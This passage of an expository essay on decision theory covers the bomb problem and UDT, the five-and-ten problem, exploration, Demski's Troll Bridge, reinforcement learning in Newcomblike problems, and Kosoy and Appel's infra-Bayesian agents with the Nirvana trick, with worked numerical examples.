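Timing raises another difficulty. The predictor is long dead and may have made her forecast before the agent was born. If she did, then under CDT he never has a reason to become a left-taker, just as he wouldn't if the forecast had been made from his DNA at birth. Only someone who could have shaped him before the forecast had a reason to make him one. MacAskill accepts something similar about his own child. If the only predictors were long dead and he knew what their boxes contained, he would hope that his child followed CDT, even if she didn't know the contents. Global CDT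 therefore recommends the left-taker's disposition only to people who can acquire it before the forecast, while UDT recommends it to everyone.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* tries to keep UDT's recommendation without calling the act rational. It proposes that readers commit now to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, including in situations they have never thought about. In its example, the man in front of the bomb weeps, reaches for Right, and finally takes Left because he can't betray his past self. Its author admits that people may not be capable of this when their lives are at stake.

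This helps explain why someone might take Left, but it doesn't settle whether he should. If the man cares more about loyalty to his past self than about staying alive, he should take Left under CDT too, just as a proud man should defy a blackmailer. Otherwise, he needs another reason to take Left and burn.

### What the bomb should make him believe

An agent who sees the bomb can conclude that the predictor has failed only if he is sure that he is a left-taker, and hardly anyone could be sure enough. A right-taker is about 10²⁴ times as likely as a left-taker to find a bomb. If the agent began by thinking that he was equally likely to be either, seeing the bomb should make him almost certain that he will take Right and pay. To give even odds that the predictor made a mistake, he would have to have started with no more than about one chance in 10²⁴ of being a right-taker. Someone who has merely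 resolved to take Left should conclude from the bomb that he will lose his nerve and take Right.

If he is that sure, he should doubt what he has heard about the predictor. One of MacAskill's readers thinks the man is more likely to be misinformed about her than to have encountered her one mistake in 10²⁴. It is hard to see what evidence could support such an error rate. If she made one prediction per second for each of eight billion people, she would need about four million years to make 10²⁴ predictions.

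Suppose that before seeing the boxes, the agent gave one chance in a billion to the predictor being a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. If he is certain that he takes Left, then once he sees the bomb, he should think fraud 10¹⁵ times as likely as a prediction error. A follower of UDT still takes Left, just as he pays a likely con artist in counterfactual mugging, and burns to death almost certain that no accurate predictor was involved. He takes Left because, judged before he sees the boxes, the possibility of fraud adds only a cent to the expected cost of doing so, if he values his life at $10 million.

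However, UDT also tells him to pay if his initial doubt was greater than about one in 100,000. Almost anyone should doubt a claimed error rate of one in 10²⁴ more than that, so outside the thought experiment, followers of all these theories should take Right. MacAskill can stipulate that the man has no such doubts, but readers may find it hard to set aside their own, and some of the intuition in favour of paying may come from those doubts.

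He might also wonder whether he is the simulation. As in counterfactual mugging, this can change what CDT recommends, but here its recommendation depends on what he already expects to do. If he expects to take Right, he thinks that the simulated man and the real one will both see a bomb, so he gives himself an even chance of being real and won't risk his life to save somebody $100. If he expects to take Left, he thinks he is almost certainly the simulation, because real people who take Left hardly ever see a bomb. CDT then tells him to take Left if he cares about the real man, because taking Right would put a bomb in Left, which the real man is going to take. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this suggestion by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious man knows he is real.

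The verdict changes again if the simulated man saw an empty Left box. He would have taken it because it was free, so the predictor should have left the real box empty too. The bomb is then her mistake, and her forecast didn't depend on what the real man does when he sees it. As another reader observes, even followers of FDT and UDT should therefore pay for the Right box.

As in the flood case, what FDT recommends depends on how the predictor made her forecast. If she had used only the man's nationality, an example from MacAskill, FDT would recommend paying. MacAskill thinks there is no sharp line between such a statistical regularity and a simulation, and that there is often no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and shows none where an ordinary one shows a minus sign. It may be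 computing something different, or its users may just read the sign differently. If there is no fact about which is happening in such cases, there may be no fact about whether FDT recommends that the man burn.

Heighn replies that the two calculators depend on the same function however people read the sign. Demski accepts that the problem is serious for FDT. He thinks UDT avoids it in simple one-player games whose rules specify how each policy affects what the player will see. The bomb case can be written as such a game if the rules include the predictor's error rate.

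## Actions an agent almost never takes

Even in an ordinary situation, an agent may consider an act that it almost never performs. To decide against the act, it has to estimate what would happen if it went ahead, but it has little experience to base this estimate on. If it is certain that it won't perform the act, it may be unable to make an estimate at all.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a deterministic computer program that knows its own source code and cares only about money. Suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. To follow EDT, it must calculate its expected winnings conditional on taking the $10. That value is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability that the agent takes the $10, which is zero.

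In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor explains how this could lead the agent to take the $5 every time. If its program happens to fill the gap with a low number for the $10, the agent takes the $5, as it expected to. It is right about everything it observes, and it could discover its mistake about the $10 only by taking the $10. The agent misses out because of its own forecast, unlike the one-boxer with an empty box, who missed out because of somebody else's. The agent could also end up always taking the $10 because it expects something bad to follow from taking the $5.

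A follower of CDT takes the $10, because imagining an outside intervention gives an answer even for acts of probability zero. Taylor points out that the answer can be strange, because a program that always takes the $10 could take the $5 only if a law of physics failed, and that failure might have other consequences. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call suppositions about something logically impossible "counterpossibles". They think that agents who are part of the world they reason about need a theory of counterpossibles.

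The agent could avoid the problem by being unsure what it will do, but Demski and Garrabrant explain why this is difficult. A standard Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the output of a known program. They add that more realistic reasoners can run into the same problem.

An agent that relies on proofs can also end up taking the $5 when it could have taken the $10. Suppose its program takes the $5 as soon as it proves the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would not take the $10, and the statement would be true, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent can therefore prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it takes the $5.

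### Exploration

The simplest fix is for the agent to explore by taking each act at random with some small probability. If it takes the $10 with probability ε, its expected winnings conditional on doing so are 10ε/ε, or $10, however small ε is. Taylor calls the mistaken state "extremely unstable" for this reason. Exploration also gives a learner some experience of every act.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares exploration to the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately performs any act that it proves it won't perform. If its logic is consistent, the agent can therefore never prove that it will avoid a particular act. Under a probabilistic version of the rule, the agent performs any act whose probability is zero, or below some small threshold.

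In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that explores by randomly taking $5 instead of $10 in 1% of its choices loses only five cents per choice on average. But Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent exploring at random would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one. At a rate of 1%, it would more likely than not press the button within 69 choices. He would rather have agents experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. Under that rule, an agent that wrongly believes a harmless button is deadly will never learn that it is harmless.

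### Learning from random one-boxing

Exploration can mislead a learner when a predictor is involved. Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem with an opaque box many times. It usually takes both boxes, but in a random 1% of rounds it takes only the opaque box. It tracks its average winnings from each act and gradually shifts towards the act with the higher average. The predictor never makes a mistake, but the winnings the learner observes depend on what the predictor is forecasting.

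| What the predictor forecasts | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's usual choice | $0 | $1,000 |
| The learner's probability of one-boxing (1%) | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| The act itself, including random choices | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor forecasts only the learner's usual choice and the learner usually two-boxes, the opaque box is always empty. The learner gets nothing whenever it one-boxes, so it concludes that two-boxing is better. Its average payoff for one-boxing is accurate, but only for an agent that usually two-boxes. If it usually one-boxed, it would find the million in the box every time.

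A learner that starts out usually one-boxing doesn't benefit for long. If it takes both boxes in a random 1% of rounds, it gets $1,001,000 in those rounds and $1,000,000 in the others, so it learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches. Once two-boxing is its usual choice, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

If the predictor also foresees the random choices, the learner gets $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes, and soon one-boxes by habit. It then averages $990,010 while still exploring 1% of the time, compared with $990 for the learner whose predictor considers only its habits.

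The predictor doesn't have to foresee the learner's random choices very often. Suppose she foresees them with probability f and otherwise predicts the learner's usual choice. If the learner usually two-boxes, random one-boxing earns an average of f × $1,000,000, so one-boxing looks better when f is above 1 in 1,000. But if f is 2 in 1,000, the learner would find a full box only about once in 50,000 rounds, so it would need a great many rounds to learn that one-boxing is better.

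### What learners settle on

The middle row of the table resembles a model in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). The learners in this model estimate the expected reward of each act and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability x, the learner's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing therefore brings 10x on average, and two-boxing brings 10x + 5. Two-boxing brings 5 more for any given x, but the learner's overall average is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to always one-box.

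Bell and colleagues study learners whose estimates become accurate and who choose the act with the highest estimate more and more reliably. They prove that any policy such a learner settles on must be "ratifiable", meaning that it includes only acts that are best for someone following that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, so these learners can never settle on the best policy.

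The result assumes that the learner never stops exploring, so that its estimates for every act become accurate. If it does stop, it could keep one-boxing forever, because it might never discover that two-boxing occasionally would yield 5 more. An agent in the five-and-ten problem needs exploration to find the better act, but here exploration prevents the learner from keeping the better policy. Philosophers disagree about whether rational policies have to be ratifiable. A causal decision theorist could see the learner's move to two-boxing as correcting a mistake.

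Some learners never settle on any policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if Death is in the same city. Death predicts the man's policy and goes where he expects the man to be. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always strongly favours the city with the higher estimated value can't converge to this policy. Learners whose probabilities change smoothly with their estimates converged in most simulations of a similar problem, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions and prove that even these learners almost surely never settle on a policy in it.

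What a learner comes to do can depend on whether the predictor forecasts its policy or its individual acts. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise unpredictably. The learner can then discover that one-boxing earns more. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments in which simple learners facing Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma came to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think forecasts of policies are more realistic for AI systems, because someone who knows a program's code may know the probability of each action without knowing which one it will randomly choose next.

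One example is an experiment in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. The experiment may show that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little to journey times. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut them off. Journeys will take longer, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. The experiment doesn't measure these effects of always driving carefully, because the drivers in it couldn't count on the car to be careful.

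A learner's reward can depend on what it would have done after a history that never happened. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent after each act, using the same history but with every past reward set to zero. The agent gets 1 if the simulated agent does the same thing and −1 if it doesn't. A learner that comes to favour an act because of its rewards may therefore be penalised for choosing it, since the simulated agent never received those rewards. An agent could do well if it guessed the rule and deliberately ignored its rewards, but it would have to do the same in the simulated history, where it has no rewards to support the guess.

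### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a predictor who punishes exploration directly. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 to the agent, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

In one version, the agent faces the bridge repeatedly. With a small probability it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. It also follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it does whatever it expects to be better. It is certain of anything it has proved. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because of the chicken rule, but not if it crosses because it expects crossing to be better.

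It seems that the agent could decide to cross and be perfectly safe. But let S be the statement "if I cross this time, the troll will blow up the bridge". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that I can prove S.
2. I then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so I won't cross because it looks better.
3. If I cross anyway, I must be exploring or following the chicken rule.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so S is true.
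5. I have now proved that if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove S.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it never crosses, whatever the odds or size of the danger. If the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, crossing would be the better bet unless the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%, but the agent would still refuse.

In the original version, the agent acts only on what it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and those axioms are inconsistent. Demski thinks refusing to cross is understandable, because the agent can't prove that its axioms are consistent. But he finds the reasoning strange, since the agent seems to think it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. He thinks an agent that can weigh probabilities is clearly making a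 mistake if it refuses.

One reader thinks the agent's reasoning sounds sane because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent can do that. Demski replies that an agent should work out what an act would lead to before deciding that only a fool would do it. A chess player who breaks this rule may avoid a move because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because he avoids it. Demski compares the agent to followers of EDT who refuse to smoke because smoking is evidence of a lesion that causes cancer. The homeowner in XOR blackmail makes a similar mistake when he pays to avoid learning that he has termites.

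Exploration doesn't help the agent, because the troll blows up the bridge at every exploratory crossing. The agent learns only what happens when it crosses at random, not what would happen if it crossed on purpose. Demski also describes an agent that learns by logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. He says, without giving the proof, that this agent might discover the argument above and stop crossing even after a long record of safe crossings.

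A simple learner that doesn't use logic can get across if it starts out optimistic. Suppose it explores 1% of the time, and half of its explorations are crossings. If it usually chooses to cross, about 99.5% of its crossings are safe, and it averages about 9.9 per crossing. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and every crossing earns −10. In both cases, the results confirm the learner's expectations. The pessimist is stuck like the honest hitchhiker, because it could cross safely if it decided to but can't learn this.

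Demski thinks this is a less serious problem, since the pessimist is reacting sensibly to its experience. He also considers a troll who punishes anyone who lacks a record of successful crossings. Nobody could build such a record, so nobody should cross. In the main version, by contrast, only the agent's own proof keeps it from crossing safely.

Removing the chicken rule would block this argument, but it would bring back the false proofs that make an agent take the $5. Demski therefore concludes that agents need either a better account of what would happen if they acted differently or some tolerance for failing at Troll Bridge.

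### Letting exploration go to zero

In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) acknowledges that the problem of conditioning on impossible acts is an important argument for CDT, although he favours EDT. In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, he argues that the two theories agree if the agent's probabilities fit its picture of causes and effects, and if it conditions on having made its decision after receiving all the inputs that led to it. One reader objects that this works only for acts with some probability of happening. Another replies that acts that never happen don't matter, but a third points out that an agent has to evaluate an act to decide never to do it.

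One of these readers suggests adding a little randomness to the agent's actions and checking what its estimates approach as the randomness goes to zero. This gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, because the estimate for taking the $10 is $10 at every level of randomness. He thinks the method should work in general unless the answer depends on how one adds the randomness, and he considers that dependence unlikely.

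In Newcomb's problem, the limiting value of one-boxing depends on whether the predictor foresees the agent's random choices. Suppose the agent two-boxes except with probability ε. If the predictor forecasts only its usual choice, one-boxing is worth $0 however small ε is, so the limit is also $0. If she foresees the random choices, both the value and the limit are $1,000,000. Taking a limit avoids dividing by zero, but the agent still has to know whether the predictor would have foreseen an act that it never performs.

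Taylor uses limits to design an agent that follows EDT and doesn't explore. Her agent consults a "conditional oracle", an imaginary device that can compare the agent's chance of success given one act with its chance given another. The oracle's answers affect what the agent does, and they must be accurate given that effect. The oracle can answer randomly, and Taylor proves that it can always meet this requirement.

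Accuracy alone doesn't rule out the bad outcome in the five-and-ten problem. If the oracle always recommended the $5, the agent would never take the $10, and any claim about taking it would count as accurate. Taylor therefore considers oracles that give every possible set of answers with at least some small probability. The agent then sometimes takes each bill, so an accurate comparison must favour the $10. She requires the real oracle's answers to be a limit of such comparisons, much as Selten's test uses smaller and smaller trembles. The real oracle must then always recommend the $10, so the agent always takes it.

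This agent never loses five cents or presses a dangerous button just to see what happens. But the oracle can compare the two bills only because the problem specifies what each is worth. An agent that doesn't know whether a button is dangerous still has to press it, find other evidence, or remain ignorant. When there are more than two acts, Taylor has the agent make a series of choices between two options, and in some cases it may avoid a good option because it expects to choose badly later. She leaves open whether her agent could fail a version of Troll Bridge.

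### When CDT and EDT agree

In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski argues that CDT and EDT agree if the agent knows its own probability for each act, gives every act a nonzero probability, and chooses at random using only those probabilities. The agent then learns nothing new about how it makes decisions by performing an act, so any remaining connection between the act and the outcome should be causal. Taylor's limits suggest a way to extend this to acts with probability zero.

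Suppose the learner knows that it one-boxes 1% of the time, and the predictor bases her forecast on that probability. Once a random draw has selected one-boxing, the learner's act gives it no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and CDT and EDT both value two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. If the predictor instead foresees the draw, the act is evidence about the box even for an agent that knows its own probabilities. EDT then recommends one-boxing, while CDT still recommends two-boxing if the agent believes that its act can't affect what is in the box.

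A supporter of Demski's view can reply that this agent has the wrong beliefs about causes. If it experimented by choosing at random, it would find the box full whenever it one-boxed and empty whenever it two-boxed. In most sciences, that result would be good evidence that the act affects the contents. An agent that accepted this would one-box under CDT too. A traditional causal decision theorist would answer that no experiment can show that the act changed the past.

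Demski also argues for agreement without relying on experiments. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Demski argues that a bookmaker can make one against an agent whose causal estimate of an act's value differs from its conditional estimate. But he notes in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that the loss is proportional to the probability of the act. If the agent would lose $10 over an act with a 50% probability, it would lose only 20 cents over one with a 1% probability, and nothing over one it never takes. The argument is therefore weakest for the acts that cause trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

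Demski collected his arguments in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), but later added that he no longer endorsed the direction it proposed. In the later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he thought that an agent's causal and conditional estimates should match in real situations, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. If the agent in Troll Bridge kept them separate, it could suppose it had proved S and still have a high causal estimate for crossing. It might then cross for a good reason, so step 2 of the proof would fail. Demski hasn't worked out in detail how such an agent would form its estimates.

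He tests the idea on a repeated Newcomb's problem that has a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box, and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Under one hypothesis, two-boxing always pays $1 more because the contents are already settled. Under another, one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. If the agent one-boxes and gets $10, a believer in the first hypothesis can say that the agent would have got $11 by two-boxing, and nobody can check because it didn't two-box.

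Demski would prefer to compare the hypotheses using bets that the bookmaker refunds if the agent doesn't take the action. Suppose the agent is equally likely to one-box or two-box. The first hypothesis then values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. The second values them at $10 and $1, and is right whichever the agent chooses. People who bet on the first hypothesis would lose money, and the agent could learn to one-box.

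Eisenstat once defended an agent that kept believing the first hypothesis, arguing that the predictor might be rewarding exploration. The predictor might put $10 in the box when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, but leave it empty if the agent would one-box because it expected to gain. Every experiment would then make one-boxing look profitable, but an agent that acted on the results would get nothing. Demski agrees that an agent couldn't learn to do well with such a predictor, but he doubts that this possibility justifies a way of learning that keeps the agent from one-boxing with an ordinary predictor.

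## Infra-Bayesian agents and predictors that sometimes err

A learner that estimates the value of each act from experience can go wrong when a predictor responds to its whole policy. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice in which the agent compares whole policies. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, have developed it since 2020. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that updateless decision theory had no complete mathematical definition until then. An infra-Bayesian agent considers the possibility that a predictor is wrong about it. Whether the agent can dismiss that possibility depends on its chance of exposing the mistake.

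### Planning for the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. If the truth isn't on the list, the agent can become confident of something false. Kosoy thinks the truth is bound to be missing from the list when someone is predicting the agent. To describe the predictor fully, the agent would need a model that included the predictor's model of the agent, and the two models would refer to each other in a circle.

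An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero. A Bayesian who believes this still needs probabilities for the remaining bits. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make every second bit zero, whatever probabilities they give the rest. For an agent that acts as well as predicts, a hypothesis is a set of environments. Each environment gives the probability of each possible next observation after any sequence of actions and observations.

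To evaluate a policy, the agent works out its expected utility in every environment in the set and takes the lowest figure. It then follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximises

min E(U | π, m),

where m ranges over the environments in the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel describe this as a game against Murphy, an imagined adversary who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst environment for it. If the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least the figure it calculated.

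Murphy cannot control chance events within an environment. If a predictor errs once in a hundred games in every environment in the set, he can't make her err more often.

This is less paranoid than it may sound, even though almost anything could be true of the parts of the world that an agent doesn't understand. The agent can also hold several hypotheses and give each a probability. It averages over them in the ordinary way, and Murphy chooses only within each one. A hypothesis that a meteor will kill everyone whatever the agent does, for example, lowers the value of every policy equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

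### The Nirvana trick

The environments in a hypothesis respond only to the agent's actions, whereas a predictor responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel handle this by constructing a separate environment for each policy the predictor might forecast. Suppose in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the large prize is $100 and the small one is $1. The agent has two policies, so there are two environments.

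| | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $100 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $101 | $1 |

With these payoffs, Murphy would choose the forecast of two-boxing whatever the agent did, leaving the opaque box empty. One-boxing would then be worth $0 and two-boxing $1, so the agent would two-box.

The solution is to change the payoffs wherever the agent contradicts the forecast. Instead of getting $0 or $101, the agent goes to Nirvana, a fictitious state with a very high reward. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so he now avoids false forecasts. One-boxing is then worth $100 and two-boxing $1, so the agent one-boxes.

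Kosoy and Appel require that Murphy can always find an environment without Nirvana, so that the agent doesn't waste effort trying to get there. An optimistic agent, which assumes the best environment, would also one-box if contradicting the forecast sent it to a fictitious hell instead.

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an EDT agent that is certain the predictor is right. The two agents choose differently in counterfactual mugging because, when the infra-Bayesian agent makes an observation, it records how much utility it would have expected from the possibilities it has ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls this record an offset.

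Suppose Omega's fair coin has landed tails and she asks for $100. The agent's offset is $5,000 in the environment where she forecasts payment, which is half of the $10,000 it would have received on heads, and zero in the environment where she forecasts refusal. If the agent pays, Murphy has to choose the first environment, because the agent would reach Nirvana in the second. Paying is therefore worth $5,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. If the agent refuses, Murphy chooses the second environment, and refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

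Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent that learns this way never disagrees with its earlier plans. This result won't persuade someone who thinks the man should ignore what he would have received on heads.

Giving Nirvana infinite reward works only if the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent that chose at random would have some chance of contradicting any definite forecast, so Murphy couldn't keep it out of Nirvana and its policy would seem infinitely good. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a random choice as a deterministic decision to use a random device in the environment. The device may be biased or missing, and a predictor may be able to foresee its output.

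### A predictor who errs once in a hundred games

Kosoy and Appel also consider transparent boxes and a predictor with a small error rate e. The large box can hold $100, and the small one holds $1. As before, the predictor considers only what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full, and the agent is a one-boxer.

If Murphy makes the forecast true, the agent finds the $100 with probability 1 − e and otherwise takes the $1. The game is then worth 100(1 − e) + e, or $99.01 when e is 0.01.

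Murphy could instead have the predictor forecast that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were full. The large box is then empty with probability 1 − e, and the agent takes $1. With probability e the box is full by mistake, and the agent contradicts the forecast by leaving the $1. If Nirvana is worth N, the game is worth (1 − e) + eN.

Murphy picks whichever is lower, so he gives up the false forecast only if

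N > 99(1 − e)/e + 1.

When e is 0.01, Nirvana has to be worth more than $9,802. If it is worth only $1,000, which is still ten times the large prize, the false forecast makes the game worth $0.99 + $10 = $10.99, and Murphy chooses that forecast. The agent would then accept a sure $50 instead of the game, although a one-boxer actually wins $99.01 on average.

| Predictor's error rate, e | Nirvana needed | True value to a one-boxer | Agent's estimate if Nirvana is worth $1,000 |
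|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $892 | $90.10 | $90.10 |
| 0.01 | $9,802 | $99.01 | $10.99 |
| 0.001 | $98,902 | $99.90 | $2.00 |
| 0.000001 | about $99 million | $100.00 | $1.00 |

A one-boxer wins more on average as the predictor becomes more accurate. But once e is below about 0.09, this agent expects to win less as accuracy improves, because it can expose a false forecast only when the predictor errs, and a more accurate predictor errs less often.

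The agent's estimate counts the predictor's mistakes twice. The error rate already accounts for them, since the one-boxer's $99.01 includes the one game in a hundred in which the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. The agent also takes Murphy's false forecasts seriously, though these exist only because Kosoy and Appel's method creates an environment for every possible forecast.

Even when Nirvana's value, N, is too small, the agent still prefers one-boxing to two-boxing as long as N is more than $101. A two-boxer does worst when the forecast is true, and then gets 1 + 100e dollars on average, or $2.00 when e is 0.01. If the forecast is two-boxing, a one-boxer and a two-boxer find the same boxes. Their payoffs differ only when the predictor errs and fills the large box, in which case the one-boxer gets Nirvana and the two-boxer gets $101. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore only e(N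 − 101), or $8.99 in the example, when it should be $97.01. If one-boxing carried a $20 fee, the agent would two-box and end up with about $77 less on average than if it had one-boxed.

### Why rare situations need a larger Nirvana

In general, let r be the probability that a mispredicted agent reaches the situation where it can contradict the forecast. Let G be how much better Nirvana is than what the agent would otherwise get there, and let L be what the false forecast would cost the agent if there were no Nirvana. If Nirvana comes later, d is the discount that the agent applies for the delay. Murphy gives up the false forecast only if

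r × d × G > L.

With transparent boxes and a 1% error rate, r is 0.01, d is 1, and L is $97.02, so G must be above $9,702. Adding the $100 that the agent would have taken from the full box gives $9,802 again.

The next table applies the condition to earlier cases. For the flood and counterfactual mugging, it assumes that the predictor makes only the errors Murphy chooses.

| Agent | Chance of exposing a false forecast, r | Nirvana needed |
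|---|---|---|
| Firm defender, attacker right 95% of the time | 0.95 | Anything better than a loss of 6.3 |
| Payer in counterfactual mugging, fair coin | 0.5 | $9,900 |
| Generous tenant, one flood in 1,000 years | 0.001 | about $1 million |
| Payer in counterfactual mugging, million-to-one coin | 0.000001 | about $10 billion |

The firm defender hardly needs a Nirvana, because an attacker who thinks he is soft will probably attack and give him the chance to prove her wrong. Even if his only reward for proving her wrong were to lose nothing, Murphy would do better to predict him correctly.

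An infra-Bayesian tenant can still choose to be generous, but only if Nirvana is very large, because a flood is so unlikely that a moderate Nirvana would hardly affect his decision. If Nirvana were worth $10,000, he would value being generous at about $10 a year, when it is really worth $999.90. If he had to spend $15 a year to keep $100 ready for the repair fund, he would decide not to be generous and lose about $985 a year.

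Kosoy and Appel can avoid all this by making Nirvana infinitely good. Any chance of Nirvana then outweighs any finite loss, so Murphy gives up a false forecast even if the agent has only one chance in a million of exposing it. In the transparent-box example, the agent would correctly value the game at $99.01 and choose as a follower of UDT would. This works for any predictor who sometimes errs, because her errors give a mispredicted one-boxer some chance of finding a full box.

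An infinite reward makes the mathematics awkward, though. For example, when the agent learns that some possibility didn't happen, it can't add an infinite value to its offset. Kosoy and Appel find it more elegant to make Nirvana the best ordinary reward, received in every round from then on. They warn that this version works only if the situation the predictor considers isn't extremely unlikely or too far in the future.

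The hitchhiker's problem shows how weak this version can be in a single episode. Suppose reaching the city without paying is worth 0.5, reaching it and paying is worth 0.4, and dying is worth 0. The driver is right 99% of the time, and Nirvana is worth 1. A policy of paying is really worth 0.396, but the agent values it at only 0.01, because Murphy has the driver take the agent for a liar. Refusing is worth 0.005, so the agent still pays. But if it could set off on foot with a 5% chance of reaching the city with its money, it would do that instead, because 5% of 0.5 is 0.025.

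### Deleting contradictions instead of rewarding them

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* presents a version of the theory without Nirvana. If the agent contradicts the forecast, that course of events stops and the model deletes its probability, so the remaining probabilities add up to less than one. The agent tries to minimise its expected loss, which ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and Murphy tries to maximise it. Deleted probability adds nothing to the loss, so Murphy has a reason to avoid contradictions.

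This gives the right answer in XOR blackmail. With a 1% chance of termites, the expected loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. A false forecast doesn't hurt an agent that refuses, so there is no need to rule one out.

In counterfactual mugging, getting $10,000 counts as a loss of 0, getting nothing as about 0.990, and paying $100 as 1. With a fair coin and a true forecast, an agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads, and on tails its payment contradicts the forecast, which removes the tails half of the probability. The expected loss is then half of 0.990, or 0.495. Murphy chooses the true forecast because it gives the higher loss. The agent still pays, because its expected loss would be 0.990 if it refused, compared with 0.5 if it pays.

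But Murphy prefers the true forecast by only 0.005. Deleting the probability has the same effect as a Nirvana worth $10,000, and the fair coin requires one worth $9,900. If the chance of tails were 40%, a payer's expected loss would be 0.4 with a true forecast and 0.594 with a false one, so Murphy would choose the false one. With the million-to-one coin, he would make paying look better than refusing by only about a millionth on this scale. The agent would still pay in a single game, but not if paying had any appreciable extra cost.

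### Many rounds

Repeating the game can make up for a small Nirvana reward. An agent that exposes a false forecast gets the best reward in that round and every later one, so Murphy loses more than in a single round. Deleting all later rounds after a contradiction has the same effect, because deleted rounds add no loss.

Suppose the game with transparent boxes repeats forever, and the agent gives each round γ times the weight of the one before. Nirvana pays $101 per round, the most that the agent could ordinarily get. With an error rate of 0.01, a correctly predicted one-boxer averages $99.01 per round. By mispredicting it for one round, Murphy will probably reduce its winnings in that round to $1, but he also has a 1% chance of sending it to Nirvana for good. He makes the forecast true if

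0.01 × (101 − 99.01) > 0.99 × (1 − γ) × (99.01 − 1).

This requires 1 − γ to be below about 0.0002. The weights of all the rounds add up to 1/(1 − γ) times the weight of the first, so the agent has to care about the equivalent of roughly 4,900 rounds. With an error rate of 0.001, the number is roughly 90,000. A patient agent can therefore value the game correctly without an infinite Nirvana, but it needs more patience if the predictor is more accurate.

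Patience doesn't help as much if the forecast concerns only one distant round. Suppose a predictor gives or withholds something now based on what she thinks the agent will do in round 1,000. If γ is 0.99, the best possible reward from round 1,000 onwards is only about 0.004% of the best possible total. Murphy would accept the agent getting that reward if a false forecast reduced the agent's total by 1% now, even if the agent were certain to expose the error eventually.

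### How far ahead a predictor may look

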